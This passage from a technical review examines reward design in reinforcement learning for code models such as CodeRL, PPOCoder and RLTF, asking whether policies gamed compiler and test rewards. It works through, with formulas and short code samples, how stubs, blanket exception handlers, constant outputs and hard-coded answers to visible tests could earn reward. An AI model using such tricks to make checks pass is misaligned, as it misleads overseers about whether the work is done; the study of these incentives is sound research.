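| Data flow | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| Syntax tree | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

So a model that was never rewarded for code that compiles reached 87.9%, more than four fifths of the way from CodeT5's 60.6% to the full system's 92.1%. On this task, PPOCoder learned mainly from reference solutions, although it is usually described as learning from compiler feedback.

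Adding the KL penalty to a reward that otherwise contained only the compiler signal also raised the compilation rate markedly. If the policy trained without the penalty had successfully gamed the reward, it should have had the higher compilation rate. Its lower rate suggests instead what Shojaee and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which the policy loses some of its earlier ability to write code.

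### Whether the gain came from easier code

Shojaee and colleagues argue that PPOCoder does not achieve its higher compilation rate by writing simpler code, which would give it fewer chances to make mistakes. For completion, they cite the stable edit similarity and exact matches as evidence that it does not write "simple, arbitrary codes that are easy to compile". For translation, they cite CodeBLEU, a score for similarity to the reference, and credit the KL penalty with preventing short, easy programs.

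The completion figures rule out blank endings on a large scale. All the original functions compile, so every exact match compiles too. Before training, 9.5% of completions (52.14 − 42.61) compiled without matching the original, and afterwards 55.1% did. Nearly all of the gain in compilation therefore comes from endings that differ from the original. If those endings had all been blank, with a similarity of zero, the average similarity would have fallen by about 20 points, but it rose by 0.7. The same argument applies to CompCoder, whose edit similarity also held steady while its compilation rate doubled.

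It is harder to tell what these endings do. If exact matches count as 100% similar, the remaining completions averaged about 45% similarity before training and 46% afterwards. Many different programs, some of them correct, are 46% similar to a given one, so the score doesn't show whether a completion is correct.

Edit similarity is only loosely related to whether code compiles or is correct. For example, the 24-character line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` doesn't compile without its last bracket, yet it is still 96% similar to the original, if similarity is one minus the ratio of edits to the longer length. With `/ 2` in place of `/ len(xs)`, it compiles but is wrong, and the similarity is 71%. A correct version written as a loop would be less similar than either. The gain could therefore plausibly come from fixing small syntax errors, because adding a missing bracket can make a program compile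 while barely changing its similarity. Wang and colleagues show an example in which small mistakes of this kind spoil four of CodeGPT's five candidates. But replacing a difficult final expression with an easy one would have a similar effect on compilation and similarity.

CodeBLEU is better suited to code than edit similarity. It combines the overlap of short token sequences, giving extra weight to keywords, with matches between syntax trees and between data-flow graphs. A stub would score badly because it lacks most of the reference's subtrees. But PPOCoder's reward also includes the syntax-tree and data-flow matches, calculated by a method taken from CodeBLEU. A stable or rising CodeBLEU score therefore partly measures what the training rewarded, so it is weak evidence that the policy didn't exploit the reward.

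Even so, CodeBLEU fell for some language pairs. From Python to C, it fell from 56.83 to 52.15 while the compilation rate rose from 70.81% to 95.80%. This might be a sign of simpler code, but the test set for that pair contained only 24 programs, so the gain in compilation rate amounts to six programs. CodeBLEU also barely reflects small errors that change a program's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, CodeT5 wrote `k >= j` instead of `k <= j`, and the program compiled but failed its tests.

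The best evidence comes from an appendix in which Shojaee and colleagues ran the translations. They took models trained on the translation data and tested them on functions in C++, Java and Python from a separate benchmark, TransCoder, which includes unit tests. Because both datasets draw on the same website, they removed the functions that also occurred in the training data, about 30% of the total. Averaged over six language pairs, the outcomes were:

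| Outcome | CodeT5 | PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| Compile error | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| Runtime error | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Failed a test | 9.95% | 13.4% |
| Timed out | 4.05% | 5.6% |

Compile errors fell by about 30 percentage points and correct translations rose by 24. Only about 5 of the 30 points moved to other kinds of failure, whereas most should have if the policy had merely learned to write code that compiles. So Shojaee and colleagues were largely right about translation, although the similarity scores in the main text could not have shown this. The result was weaker from Python to C++, where compile errors fell by 26 points but correct translations rose by only 13, and failed tests more than doubled, from 11.1% to 23.2%.

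These tests concern the full reward, including the matching terms, so they don't show that CompCoder's ±1 would have produced correct code. Nor did anyone run the completions of either system. An ablation on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with tests, suggests how far compiling and correctness can come apart. The models had trained on another dataset that has tests, so the first term of their reward reflected test results too. Starting from that term alone, Shojaee and colleagues added one matching term at a time:

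| Reward terms | Compilation rate | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| First term only | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| Plus data flow | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| Plus syntax tree | 90.2% | 18.3% |
| Plus both | 96.5% | 26.1% |

Matching syntax trees raised the compilation rate by 19 points but the share of problems solved by only about 2. Matching data flow raised the compilation rate by 4 points and the share of problems solved by about 5, so choosing between them on compilation rate alone would have meant picking the one that helped less with solving problems.

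### Similarity to a reference as a guard

The matching terms also protect against stubs, and their effect is easy to calculate. Leave the KL penalty aside and suppose that a stub always compiles but matches almost nothing in the reference, so that it earns about 1. Let $q$ be the compilation rate of honest code and $s$ the sum of its two matching scores, which can be at most 2. Honest code earns $q - (1 - q) + s$ on average, so it does better than the stub when

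$$2q - 1 + s > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

For $s$ = 1.4, an honest attempt earns 2.4 if it compiles and 0.4 if it does not, while a stub earns 1. Honest code therefore earns more on average when more than 30% of it compiles. Under CompCoder's reward, $s$ is zero, so honest code can at best tie with a stub, and only if all of it compiles.

A real stub would match a little, since it may share the function's name and arguments with the reference. If its scores add up to 0.2, a genuine attempt must compile 40% of the time to earn as much. On most language pairs, CodeT5 started above both this rate and the earlier one. That probably explains the absence of easy code in translation better than the KL penalty does, since the penalty was weakest there. With a coefficient of 0.01 and the log-probability of −40 from the earlier illustration, it would have reduced the reward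 of a policy that always wrote blanks by only 0.4.

The guard introduces its own errors because code can resemble the reference without being correct. A copy of `mean` that divides by 2 compiles and matches most of the reference's syntax tree. A correct version written as a loop also compiles but matches less of the tree, so it gets a lower reward than the faulty copy. The scores also measure only how much of the reference appears in the output and don't penalize extra code, so a policy could add code whose only effect is to match more subtrees. Repeating one subtree would not help, because PPOCoder removes each match from the list, but adding different ones would. This weakness follows from the formula, and Shojaee and colleagues do not report that any model exploited it.

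Above all, the guard needs a reference solution for every training task. Datasets built from existing code already include one, but an unproved theorem has no reference proof.

A more flexible way to use a reference is to ask another model whether the output does the same thing as the reference. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained a coding agent to repair programs that did not compile. When the reward was 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, the compilation rate rose sharply early in training and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or declined slightly. They attribute this to shortcuts such as stubs, unconditional `return` statements and commenting out the faulty line, but they do not count them.

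Their alternative reward gives 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a large model judges the repair equivalent to the developer's. With this reward and other training changes, the share of repairs that both compiled and were judged correct rose from 38.5% to 53.5%. A shortcut that only makes the code compile can earn at most half the reward, but it still has a positive group-relative advantage in a group of attempts with no correct repair. Removing the 0.5 level for compiling alone made little difference to correctness, which was 47.5% without it and 48% with it, though the compilation rate was 2 points lower without it.

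A judge can also work without a reference. Yang and colleagues added a language model that read each React app's source and rated how well it accomplished the task, and quality improved along with compilation. This requires one model call per attempt, and, as in CCrepairBench, the reward is only as reliable as the judge.

The simplest guard is to list the empty answers and give them no reward, as CompCoder did with whitespace. *SpecRL* (2026) does the same for models that write formal specifications, which state what a program must do so that a verifier can check the code against them. Every program satisfies `ensures true`, so this specification can score higher than a meaningful one that fails verification. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero reward to `ensures true`, to `requires false`, which no input can satisfy, and to any output that adds an assumption or changes the program. Like the whitespace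 rule, this list covers only the cases its designers thought of.

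## CodeRL: four reward levels for four test outcomes

For tasks with tests, PPOCoder replaced its compiler signal with a four-level reward that Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CodeRL*. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python programming problems, half of them for training. Problems have an average of 21 tests and 23 correct solutions. Most programs read their input as text and print an answer, and a typical solution has 18 lines.

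The reward $r(W)$ of a program $W$ is −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. A timeout counts as a runtime error. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests and gives one wrong answer earns −0.3, the same as a program that prints nothing. RLTF, a 2023 successor, adds credit for the tests a program passes. The order of the tests may also matter. According to the README of the public code, testing ends early once a program fails. A program that gives a wrong answer on the first test and would crash on the second therefore probably earns −0.3, but it would earn −0.6 if the two tests were swapped.

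### From a test outcome to an update

CodeT5 first learns from the correct solutions by predicting each next token. It then writes about 20 programs for every training problem, and running the tests assigns each program one of the four outcomes. A smaller model, the critic, learns to predict the outcome from the problem and the program. Reinforcement learning begins only after these steps and uses the programs already written.

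For a problem $D$ and a sampled program $W^s$ with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the gradient of the reinforcement loss is approximately

$$-\big(r(W^s) - r(W^b)\big) \sum_t \hat{q}(w_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D).$$

Here $W^b$ is the greedy program, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely next token. Its reward is the baseline, so a sampled program becomes more likely only if it did better than the model's default answer. The difference can take these values:

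| Sampled program | Greedy program does not compile | Greedy program crashes | Greedy program fails a test | Greedy program passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Crashes | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Fails a test | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passes | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

A stub that runs and prints nothing fails a test, so it gains +0.3 whenever the greedy program crashes. A correct program would gain +1.6 in that case. CodeRL keeps this gap, while group-relative advantages can erase it by dividing by the standard deviation.

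The critic supplies the weights $\hat{q}(w_t)$. It processes the program from left to right and produces an internal state at each token. During its training, it combines these states into one summary and predicts the whole program's outcome from it. To get the weights, CodeRL applies the same prediction step to each token's state separately and takes the probability of the outcome that occurred.

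Suppose a program calls `sum(x)` where it should call `sum(xs)`, and crashes. The critic might assign a crash a probability of 0.3 before the misspelt name and 0.9 after it. If the greedy program ran but failed a test, the difference in reward is −0.3, so the earlier tokens get an update of −0.09 and the later ones −0.27. RLTF later located the mistake from the error message instead of using a critic, and penalised the failing line.

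A critic built on the small version of GPT-2 correctly predicted the outcome for more than 75% of generated programs. Its errors cannot cause a failing program to be rewarded as a success, because the tests set the sign of the update and the critic only scales it. This makes it safer than a model whose output is itself the reward. The same distinction matters for models trained to predict whether Lean will accept a proof.

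The scaling can still work against rare successes. If the critic gives a correct program only a 20% chance of passing, the gain of 1.6 shrinks to 0.32. A stub is easy to classify, so its gain of 0.3 might shrink only to 0.29. These probabilities are invented, and the critic also trained on the known correct solutions, which should make it better at recognising success. A baseline normally leaves the average gradient unchanged, but this is no longer exactly true here because each weight depends on the program's outcome.

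CodeRL adds the reinforcement loss to the cross-entropy loss from the first stage, with equal weight, and has no KL penalty. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of a correct solution, so minimising it keeps correct solutions likely. In the public code, training steps alternate between generated programs and correct solutions.

### What the baseline and the critic contributed

*CodeRL* reports how often a single attempt solved one of the 5,000 test problems, a measure called pass@1:

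| Training | pass@1 on APPS |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.00% |
| Reinforcement loss alone | 1.64% |
| Without the greedy baseline | 1.36% |
| Without the critic | 1.62% |
| Complete method | 2.20% |

The complete method solved the equivalent of about ten more problems than the model it started from. Every reduced version did worse than no reinforcement learning.

The baseline mattered most. About 98% of attempts failed, so without it, training mostly made programs less likely. The baseline is also what lets training make a stub more likely.

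These results are out of date. Two years after CodeRL, *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a pass@1 of 39.3% for GPT-4o in Python on a dataset that includes a cleaned-up version of APPS, and models have improved greatly since. The ablations are still useful because they come from the first system to use the four-level reward.

The critic's contribution is less certain than the table suggests. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) applied CodeRL's method to a 300-million-parameter model and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 24.2%, compared with 21.3% after further supervised training. Their own method, whose critic gives one score to the whole program, reached 25.5%. Scoring individual tokens in that method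 often made training worse, which they attribute to training the critic on a summary of the program and then using it on single tokens. CodeRL's critic has the same mismatch, yet removing the critic lowered CodeRL's score on APPS. The models and tasks differ, so both findings may be right.

Gorinski and colleagues also attribute most of CodeRL's improvement to critic sampling, a procedure used after training. The model writes many programs and runs them on the examples in the problem description. A version of the critic then picks promising beginnings from the programs that passed, and the model writes new endings for them. With this procedure and a step for repairing failed programs, about 21% of the APPS problems had a correct program among 1,000 attempts. This result is weak evidence about the reward, because extra attempts help even if the policy stays the same.

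### When a stub beats an honest attempt

Let $p$ be the share of honest attempts that pass, $c$ the share that do not compile and $r$ the share that crash or run out of time. The rest run and fail a test. An honest attempt earns on average

$$p - c - 0.6r - 0.3(1 - p - c - r) = -0.3 + 1.3p - 0.7c - 0.3r.$$

A stub always earns −0.3, assuming that no test expects empty output. Honest code therefore does better only if

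$$1.3p > 0.7c + 0.3r.$$

At CodeRL's final pass rate of 2.2%, the left side is 0.0286. Even if every program compiles, the stub has a higher expected reward when the crash rate is above about 9.5%. Each percentage point of compile errors lowers this limit by 2.3 points, so at 4.1% compile errors the stub has a higher expected reward even if no program crashes.

The policy sees the problem before it writes, so it could answer easy problems honestly and write stubs for the hard ones. APPS has three levels of difficulty, and the pass rates before reinforcement learning give very different limits:

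| Difficulty | Pass rate | Crash rate above which a stub earns more, if everything compiles |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 6.60% | 28.6% |
| Interview | 1.03% | 4.5% |
| Competition | 0.30% | 1.3% |

These pass rates are for test problems, and the model probably did better on its training problems. But the limits are low. When Shojaee and colleagues ran CodeT5's translations for PPOCoder, 11.1% crashed, and translating a short function is easier than solving a contest problem from its description.

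A stronger model has less reason to write stubs. If every program compiles, honest code earns a higher average reward than stubs once more than 18.75% of attempts pass, regardless of how many crash. Above 35%, it earns more however the other attempts fail. These thresholds apply to each problem separately, so a model that solves half of a benchmark can still earn more from stubs on the half it cannot solve.

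Subtracting the greedy program's reward does not remove the incentive. If the greedy program has itself become a stub, another stub gains nothing, and an honest attempt gains $1.3p - 0.7c - 0.3r$ on average before the critic's weights are applied. This is negative exactly when the stub earns more, so training would make honest attempts even less likely.

### Catching the exception

A policy can also avoid the crash penalty without giving up on the task. Take a program that should read a list of numbers and print their mean:

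```python
xs = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(sum(x) / len(xs))
```

It stops with a `NameError` and earns −0.6. The next version catches the error and does nothing about it:

```python
try:
    xs = list(map(int, input().split()))
    print(sum(x) / len(xs))
except Exception:
    pass
```

This program prints nothing, fails the test and receives −0.3, which halves the penalty without fixing the mistake. This is error suppression, which means catching a failure so that nothing reports it while the task stays undone.

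Wrapping a real attempt in `try` and `except` is usually a better choice for the policy than a stub, because a correct program stays correct and can still earn the full reward. If the wrapper catches every crash, a real attempt earns $-0.3 + 1.3p - 0.7c$ on average. This is $0.3r$ more than the same attempt earns without the wrapper, and if everything compiles, it is also more than the stub earns at any pass rate above zero. A policy that optimised this reward well would therefore tend to write real attempts inside a blanket exception handler. Researchers later observed exception catching in Kevin, a model that writes code for graphics processors.

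A program can also score lower than a stub without containing this kind of mistake. One APPS problem is to find the greatest common divisor of $a!$ and $b!$, where one of the numbers $a$ and $b$ may be as large as a billion. *CodeRL* includes a program from the trained model that calculates both factorials in full. The program passes the example in the problem description but runs out of time on a hidden test with $b$ = 399,603,090. Its method is sound, and critic sampling made the one change it needed, which was to stop both loops at the smaller number. On the training scale, the slow program would earn −0.6, less than the −0.3 for a program that printed nothing.

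### The errors that rose and fell

Le and colleagues compared CodeT5 with and without CodeRL by running 200 programs for each test problem. If training had made stubs or error suppression much more common, crashes should have fallen and failed tests risen. The changes they report go the other way:

| Outcome | More stubs | More error suppression | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | Down | No change | Down |
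| Runtime error | Down | Down | Up |
| Failed test | Up | Up | Down |
| Passed every test | Down | No change | Up |

This is the best evidence that CodeRL did not game its reward on a large scale, though other changes could hide a small number of stubs. An earlier supplement to *CodeRL* (2022) reports that runtime errors fell along with compile errors in the same comparison. The later version is probably more reliable because it discusses the two kinds of error separately and explains why runtime errors rose. Even in the earlier version, failed tests fell, which we would not expect from either kind of gaming.

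Le and colleagues explain that programs with fewer compile errors still have runtime errors. If a program has a missing colon and an undefined variable, the undefined variable shows up only after the model fixes the colon. That fix raises the reward from −1 to −0.6 and brings the program one mistake closer to working. But the reward would rise just as much if the model fixed the syntax of a program whose method could not solve the problem.

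The paper prints three programs for the factorial problem, and none is a stub or catches an exception. But they illustrate what the method can do and are not a random sample. The README describes how to generate and test programs and how to train the critic and the policy. It mentions no filter for stubs or check for caught exceptions, so there is no sign that Le and colleagues encountered either problem and removed it.

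The released training programs are a further, weaker clue. A GitHub user, xylankant (2023), remarked in *Critic Training pre-processing steps* that all of them looked like "good" code. When the same user sampled from a published CodeT5 model, it often produced no code, only repeated phrases from the problem description. The user asked whether the instructions left out a processing step, but the discussion ends without an answer from the developers. The outputs may have differed because the user sampled from the pretrained model, which had not yet trained on the APPS solutions. In any case, the released programs were inputs to reinforcement learning, so they could not contain habits that the policy later picked up from the reward.

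### Why CodeRL may have avoided stubs

The reward favours stubs on hard problems, but Le and colleagues report no collapse into stubs. They did not investigate why, so the explanations below are inferences from the method.

The cross-entropy loss is probably the main protection. Suppose the policy writes a stub with probability $s$ and otherwise writes what it wrote before. If a stub earns $a$ more than an average honest attempt, the expected reward rises by $as$. At the same time, every correct solution becomes less likely by a factor of $1 - s$, which adds $-\log(1-s)$ to the loss. With equal weights, the net benefit is

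$$as + \log(1-s) \le (a-1)s,$$

which is negative whenever $a$ is below 1. On CodeRL's scale, $a$ cannot exceed 0.7, the distance from a compile error to a failed test. Adding stubs would therefore always make the combined objective worse, provided the correct solutions contain none.

Exception handlers do occur in real code, so their calculation is slightly different. Suppose 1% of the correct solutions have a blanket handler and a third of honest attempts crash. Adding a handler then raises the average reward by 0.1. The best trade-off between the two losses raises the share of programs with a handler from 1% to only about 1.1%, which is too small a change to notice in the outcomes.

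Both calculations assume that training sums the cross-entropy loss over all the tokens of a solution. If training instead averaged the loss over 200 tokens but left the reward at full strength, the best policy in the second example would wrap about 95% of its programs in a handler. Equal weighting protects the policy from this only if the two losses are on comparable scales.

The run with only the reinforcement loss had no such protection, and its pass@1 fell from 2.00% to 1.64%. Gaming could explain the fall, but so could forgetting, which Shojaee and colleagues suspected when they trained PPOCoder without a KL penalty. The published breakdown of outcomes compares only the complete system with plain CodeT5, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

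A second likely reason is that CodeRL drew its samples in advance. In most reinforcement learning, a policy that starts to write more stubs also trains on more stubs, which can make it write even more. CodeRL's samples came from the warmed-up model and stayed fixed, with 20 programs for each of 5,000 problems, or about 100,000 in total. If one in a thousand was a stub, and each gained +0.3, their combined weight would be 30, compared with about 116,000 for the correct solutions, which each have a weight of 1. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, but it would have to be far higher for the stubs to matter much.

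The effect of the model's weakness is harder to assess. A small model trained on real solutions may seldom write a stub or a blanket handler, and with a fixed set of samples it cannot discover either by experiment. But a weak model also has a low pass rate, which is when stubs increase the reward most, so weakness alone explains little.

Later experiments that drew fresh samples help only in part. Gorinski and colleagues sampled afresh for their own method and, in one run, removed both the KL penalty and the stored correct solutions they normally mixed in. Pass@1 was still 24.2%, so the policy had not turned to stubs, but it had become less varied. It solved 45.0% of problems within 100 attempts, compared with 57.1% for the original model. Their reward gave −10 to a program that did not compile and between 0 and 50 to one that did, depending on the share of tests passed. A program that crashed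 on every test earned 0, the same as a stub, so catching the exception would have gained nothing. The starting pass rate was 15.6%, so honest code also earned comfortably more than stubs on average.

Dou and colleagues used a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and harder problems. Before training, its pass@1 ranged from 2.4% in Bash to 10.5% in Java. They drew 16 fresh programs per problem, trained with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.02, and report a significant improvement. So a low pass rate and fresh samples do not immediately lead to collapse, at least with a KL penalty. But both teams chose the model version that did best on a validation set. If a policy had improved at first and later started writing stubs, the results would not include that later stage.

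### Hard-coding answers to visible tests

Stubs and caught exceptions exploit partial credit. Le and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of a false pass, in a remark about MBPP. Each MBPP problem has three tests, and the usual prompt includes them, expected answers and all. A model asked for the mean of a list might therefore see that `mean([1, 2, 3])` should be 2 and `mean([4, 8])` should be 6. It could write this:

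```python
def mean(xs):
    if xs == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 2
    if xs == [4, 8]:
        return 6
    return 5
```

If the third expected answer is 5, the function passes every test and would earn +1. The supplement to *CodeRL* warns that visible tests might encourage models to overfit by "hard-coding an if-expression very occasionally". It gives no example or count with this remark, so it is unclear whether Le and colleagues had seen such programs or only expected them. The researchers kept the tests in the prompt so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

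The reward did not teach CodeRL to hard-code answers on MBPP, because the model was trained on APPS and only tested on MBPP. It solved 63.0% of MBPP problems within 80 attempts, compared with 60.2% for CodeT5 after supervised training on APPS. A hard-coded answer would have counted as a solution in both figures.

APPS offers less opportunity to earn reward by storing answers. The problem descriptions include examples, about two per problem in the test set, but the outcome depends on hidden tests. A program that stores only the answers to the examples will normally fail the hidden tests and earn −0.3, like any other wrong program that runs. Critic sampling could still select it, because it uses the examples to choose which programs to build on. Le and colleagues found large gaps between results on the examples and on the hidden tests, and warn that wrong programs can pass the examples.

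A simple remedy is to hide the expected answers from the model. When Gorinski and colleagues trained on MBPP, they gave the model the description and the first line of the function but not the tests. They also generated tests automatically for other functions and discarded any function whose tests all had the same expected result. Otherwise, the model could have earned the full reward on some tasks by writing a function that always returned `False`, even though it never saw the tests.

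## RLTF: penalties on the failing line and credit for tests passed

CodeRL learned from a fixed set of stored programs, and its reward did not depend on which line failed or how many tests a program passed. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) kept the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 model and the APPS problems, but it generated new programs during training, penalized the failing line, and gave more credit to programs that passed more tests.

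Two copies of the model share their weights during training. One generates programs and tests them, and the other trains on the results. A buffer holds the latest 6,400 programs. As in CodeRL, half of the training steps use reinforcement learning and half use correct solutions, and the loss has no KL penalty.

Training on fresh samples removes one likely reason CodeRL avoided stubs, because if stubs earn reward, the model can now produce more of them and be rewarded for those too. The training steps on correct solutions still discourage this.

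RLTF adds three signals to the loss on correct solutions: CodeRL's four-level reward for the whole program, a penalty on the line that caused an error, and a reward for the share of tests passed.

### Penalizing a single line

When Python stops with an error, the message usually names a line. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors by how much of the program to penalize:

| Penalty on | Errors |
|---|---|
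| The whole program | Timeout, too much recursion, syntax error in a program that hit the length limit |
| The reported line | Other syntax errors, undefined name, wrong type or value, index out of range, missing key, failed import, division by zero, reading past the end of the input, anything not listed elsewhere |
| Nothing | Unclosed triple quotes, wrong indentation |

A timeout usually results from the program's overall method rather than a single line. Quote and indentation errors are exempt because they have many causes and the error message does not locate them reliably.

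The penalty is 0.3. Since a single line has few tokens, RLTF multiplies it by a weight $\alpha = T/n$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the program and $n$ the number in the line. The loss for a faulty line is then

$$L_{\text{line}} = 0.3\,\alpha \sum_{t \in \text{line}} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D),$$

and minimising it makes the line's tokens less likely. In a program of 200 tokens with a faulty line of 10, the weight is 20. Each token on that line therefore gets a penalty of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the other 190 get none. The total is 60, the same as for a penalty of 0.3 on all 200 tokens. In a program twice as long, the same line would get 12 per token.

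Penalizing the failing line makes it less likely without indicating what should replace it. For example, a program that reads a list `xs` and ends with `print(sum(x) / len(xs))` stops with a `NameError`. Changing `x` to `xs` removes the penalty, but so does deleting the line or catching the error with `try` and `except`. Only the other signals distinguish between these changes. The corrected program can earn +1 on the four-level scale, while the other two print nothing and earn −0.3, which is still more than the −0.6 for the crash.

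When training makes a token less likely, most of the lost probability goes to alternatives that were already likely. For a model that keeps training on correct solutions, those alternatives are usually other ways of writing the line, so the model probably deletes the failing line less often than one would expect from the penalty alone.

The message can also name the wrong line. Here the mistake is in the first line, which leaves the numbers as text:

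```python
xs = input().split()
print(sum(xs) / len(xs))
```

Python reports a `TypeError` on the second line, where `sum` tries to add text to a number. RLTF would penalize that line, although it is correct and the program needs it. Gupta and colleagues had left line numbers out of RLAssist for this reason. Liu and colleagues assume that fixing the reported line will stop the error from recurring. That is true of a misspelt name, but not in this example.

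### Crediting the share of tests passed

The third signal is

$$R_{\text{share}} = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{total tests}}.$$

RLTF's reward for tests passed runs from −0.3 for a program that passes no tests to +1 for one that passes all of them. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests gets 0.94 from this reward, compared with −0.3 under CodeRL.

But a program can pass tests without attempting to solve the problem. Suppose the answer is always "YES" or "NO", and half of the tests expect "NO". A stub that ignores its input and prints "NO" earns −0.3 + 1.3 × 0.5 = +0.35, which is 0.65 more than a stub that prints nothing. A real attempt that passes a fifth of the tests earns −0.04.

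The four-level reward offsets part of this, because the constant answer fails some tests and gets −0.3 there. Its total is 0.05. Let $p$ be the probability that an honest attempt passes everything and $m$ the average share of tests it passes. If honest attempts never crash, their total averages $-0.6 + 1.3(p + m)$, which is higher than 0.05 when

$$p + m > 0.5.$$

At a pass rate of 1.4%, roughly what RLTF achieved on APPS, honest attempts would have to pass almost 49% of the tests on average. Crashes would raise this threshold.

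RLTF takes the best program the model has written so far for the same problem as a baseline, and subtracts its reward from the four-level reward and the share of tests, but not from the line penalty. The share signal therefore makes the constant answer "NO" more likely only until some earlier program has passed half the tests. After that, another "NO" gains nothing, but a real attempt that passes a fifth of the tests still ranks below it, getting −0.39 and becoming less likely.

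All this follows from the formulas. Liu and colleagues do not report that their model wrote constant answers, or that they looked for them.

### Fewer errors, more failed tests

Adding the signals one at a time raised pass@1 on APPS by small steps:

| Training | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 1.30% |
| Plus four-level reward | 1.37% |
| Plus line penalty | 1.41% |
| Plus share of tests | 1.45% |

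The whole gain is seven or eight of the 5,000 test problems. It is more convincing with many attempts, since the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts rose from 17.8% to 19.9%. A larger model, CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 2.04% of problems on the first attempt, up from 1.64%.

Fresh sampling mattered about as much as the new signals. With stored programs, the four-level reward gave 1.29%, no better than training on correct solutions alone. Differences between evaluations are also larger than any of these gains. When Liu and colleagues ran the released CodeRL model, they measured 1.30%, below the 2.20% that Le and colleagues had reported.

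Training reduced the share of CodeGen's programs that stopped with an error, and both passes and failed tests became more common. Liu and colleagues explain that a program whose error has gone must either pass or fail its tests. Real repair and gaming the reward would both produce this shift. If a program has a bad method and a misspelt variable, fixing the spelling moves it from "error" to "failed test", but so can catching the exception or deleting the faulty line.

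The rise in passes shows that some of the change was genuine and makes a general collapse into stubs very unlikely. The slight rise in timeouts is weak further evidence against such a collapse, because a stub finishes at once. Neither fact shows how the additional failing programs came to run without errors. CodeRL's results were easier to interpret because crashes rose and failed tests fell.

Sampling during training also exposed a weakness in the testing software. The public APPS code used `try` and `except` to keep running when a tested program failed, but these cannot catch a segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a process for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. One such program could leave the main program stuck and halt the supply of new samples. Liu and colleagues fixed this by running every test in a separate process. The problem they describe was accidental,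 but a program that shares a process with its tests could in principle also interfere with its own scoring.

### StepCoder: starting near the end

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the four-level reward but made the task easier. At first the policy receives most of a correct solution and writes only the end. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, and this repeats until the policy writes the whole program. StepCoder also updates the policy only on code that the tests executed, since unexecuted code cannot have affected the reward.

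Dou and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS, and applied the older methods to the same model:

| Method | pass@1 on APPS+ |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2% |
| Supervised training | 29.8% |
| Plain PPO | 31.7% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| StepCoder without the curriculum | 34.6% |
| StepCoder without the masking | 35.5% |
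| StepCoder | 36.1% |

RLTF's additions gained one percentage point over plain PPO, and the curriculum alone gained almost four. On HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, RLTF scored 76.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 78.0%, and StepCoder scored 78.7%.

The curriculum probably also weakens the incentive to write stubs, though Dou and colleagues do not discuss this. A policy that has to write only the last few lines can pass more than 35% of the time, even on problems it could never solve from scratch, and above that rate a real attempt earns more than a stub. The incentive may return whenever the starting point moves earlier in the program and the pass rate drops.

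Compile errors became rarer, but runtime errors and failed tests remained common. The results do not show whether the four levels themselves helped, because the comparison does not include a version with a simple pass/fail reward.

Line-level feedback can also come from a trained model. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model alter correct programs one line at a time and used the tests to label each altered line as good or bad. A second model was trained to predict these labels and then scored every line during reinforcement learning. Unlike RLTF's penalty, this score can favour a good replacement for a bad line, but the scoring model correctly classified only 65% of the bad lines in its test set. On an extended version of MBPP, the new method's pass@1 was 18.7%, compared with 18.1% for CodeRL, 18.5% for PPOCoder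 and 18.0% for the starting model. With 80 attempts per problem, it solved 63.8% of the problems and CodeRL solved 61.0%, a larger gap than at pass@1.

### Pass rates against a pass/fail reward

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of partial credit. It compares a reward equal to the share of tests passed with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward corresponds to RLTF's third signal. The comparison does not cover the difference between a compile error and a crash, because both earn zero under either reward.

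The experiment used three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and 3,521 training problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of contest and interview problems. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 fresh attempts at each problem. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty and kept all other settings the same. They trained with GRPO and, for one model, also with RLOO, which subtracts the other attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

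On 403 new problems, the results were as follows. Pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct program among 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, pass/fail | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, pass/fail | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
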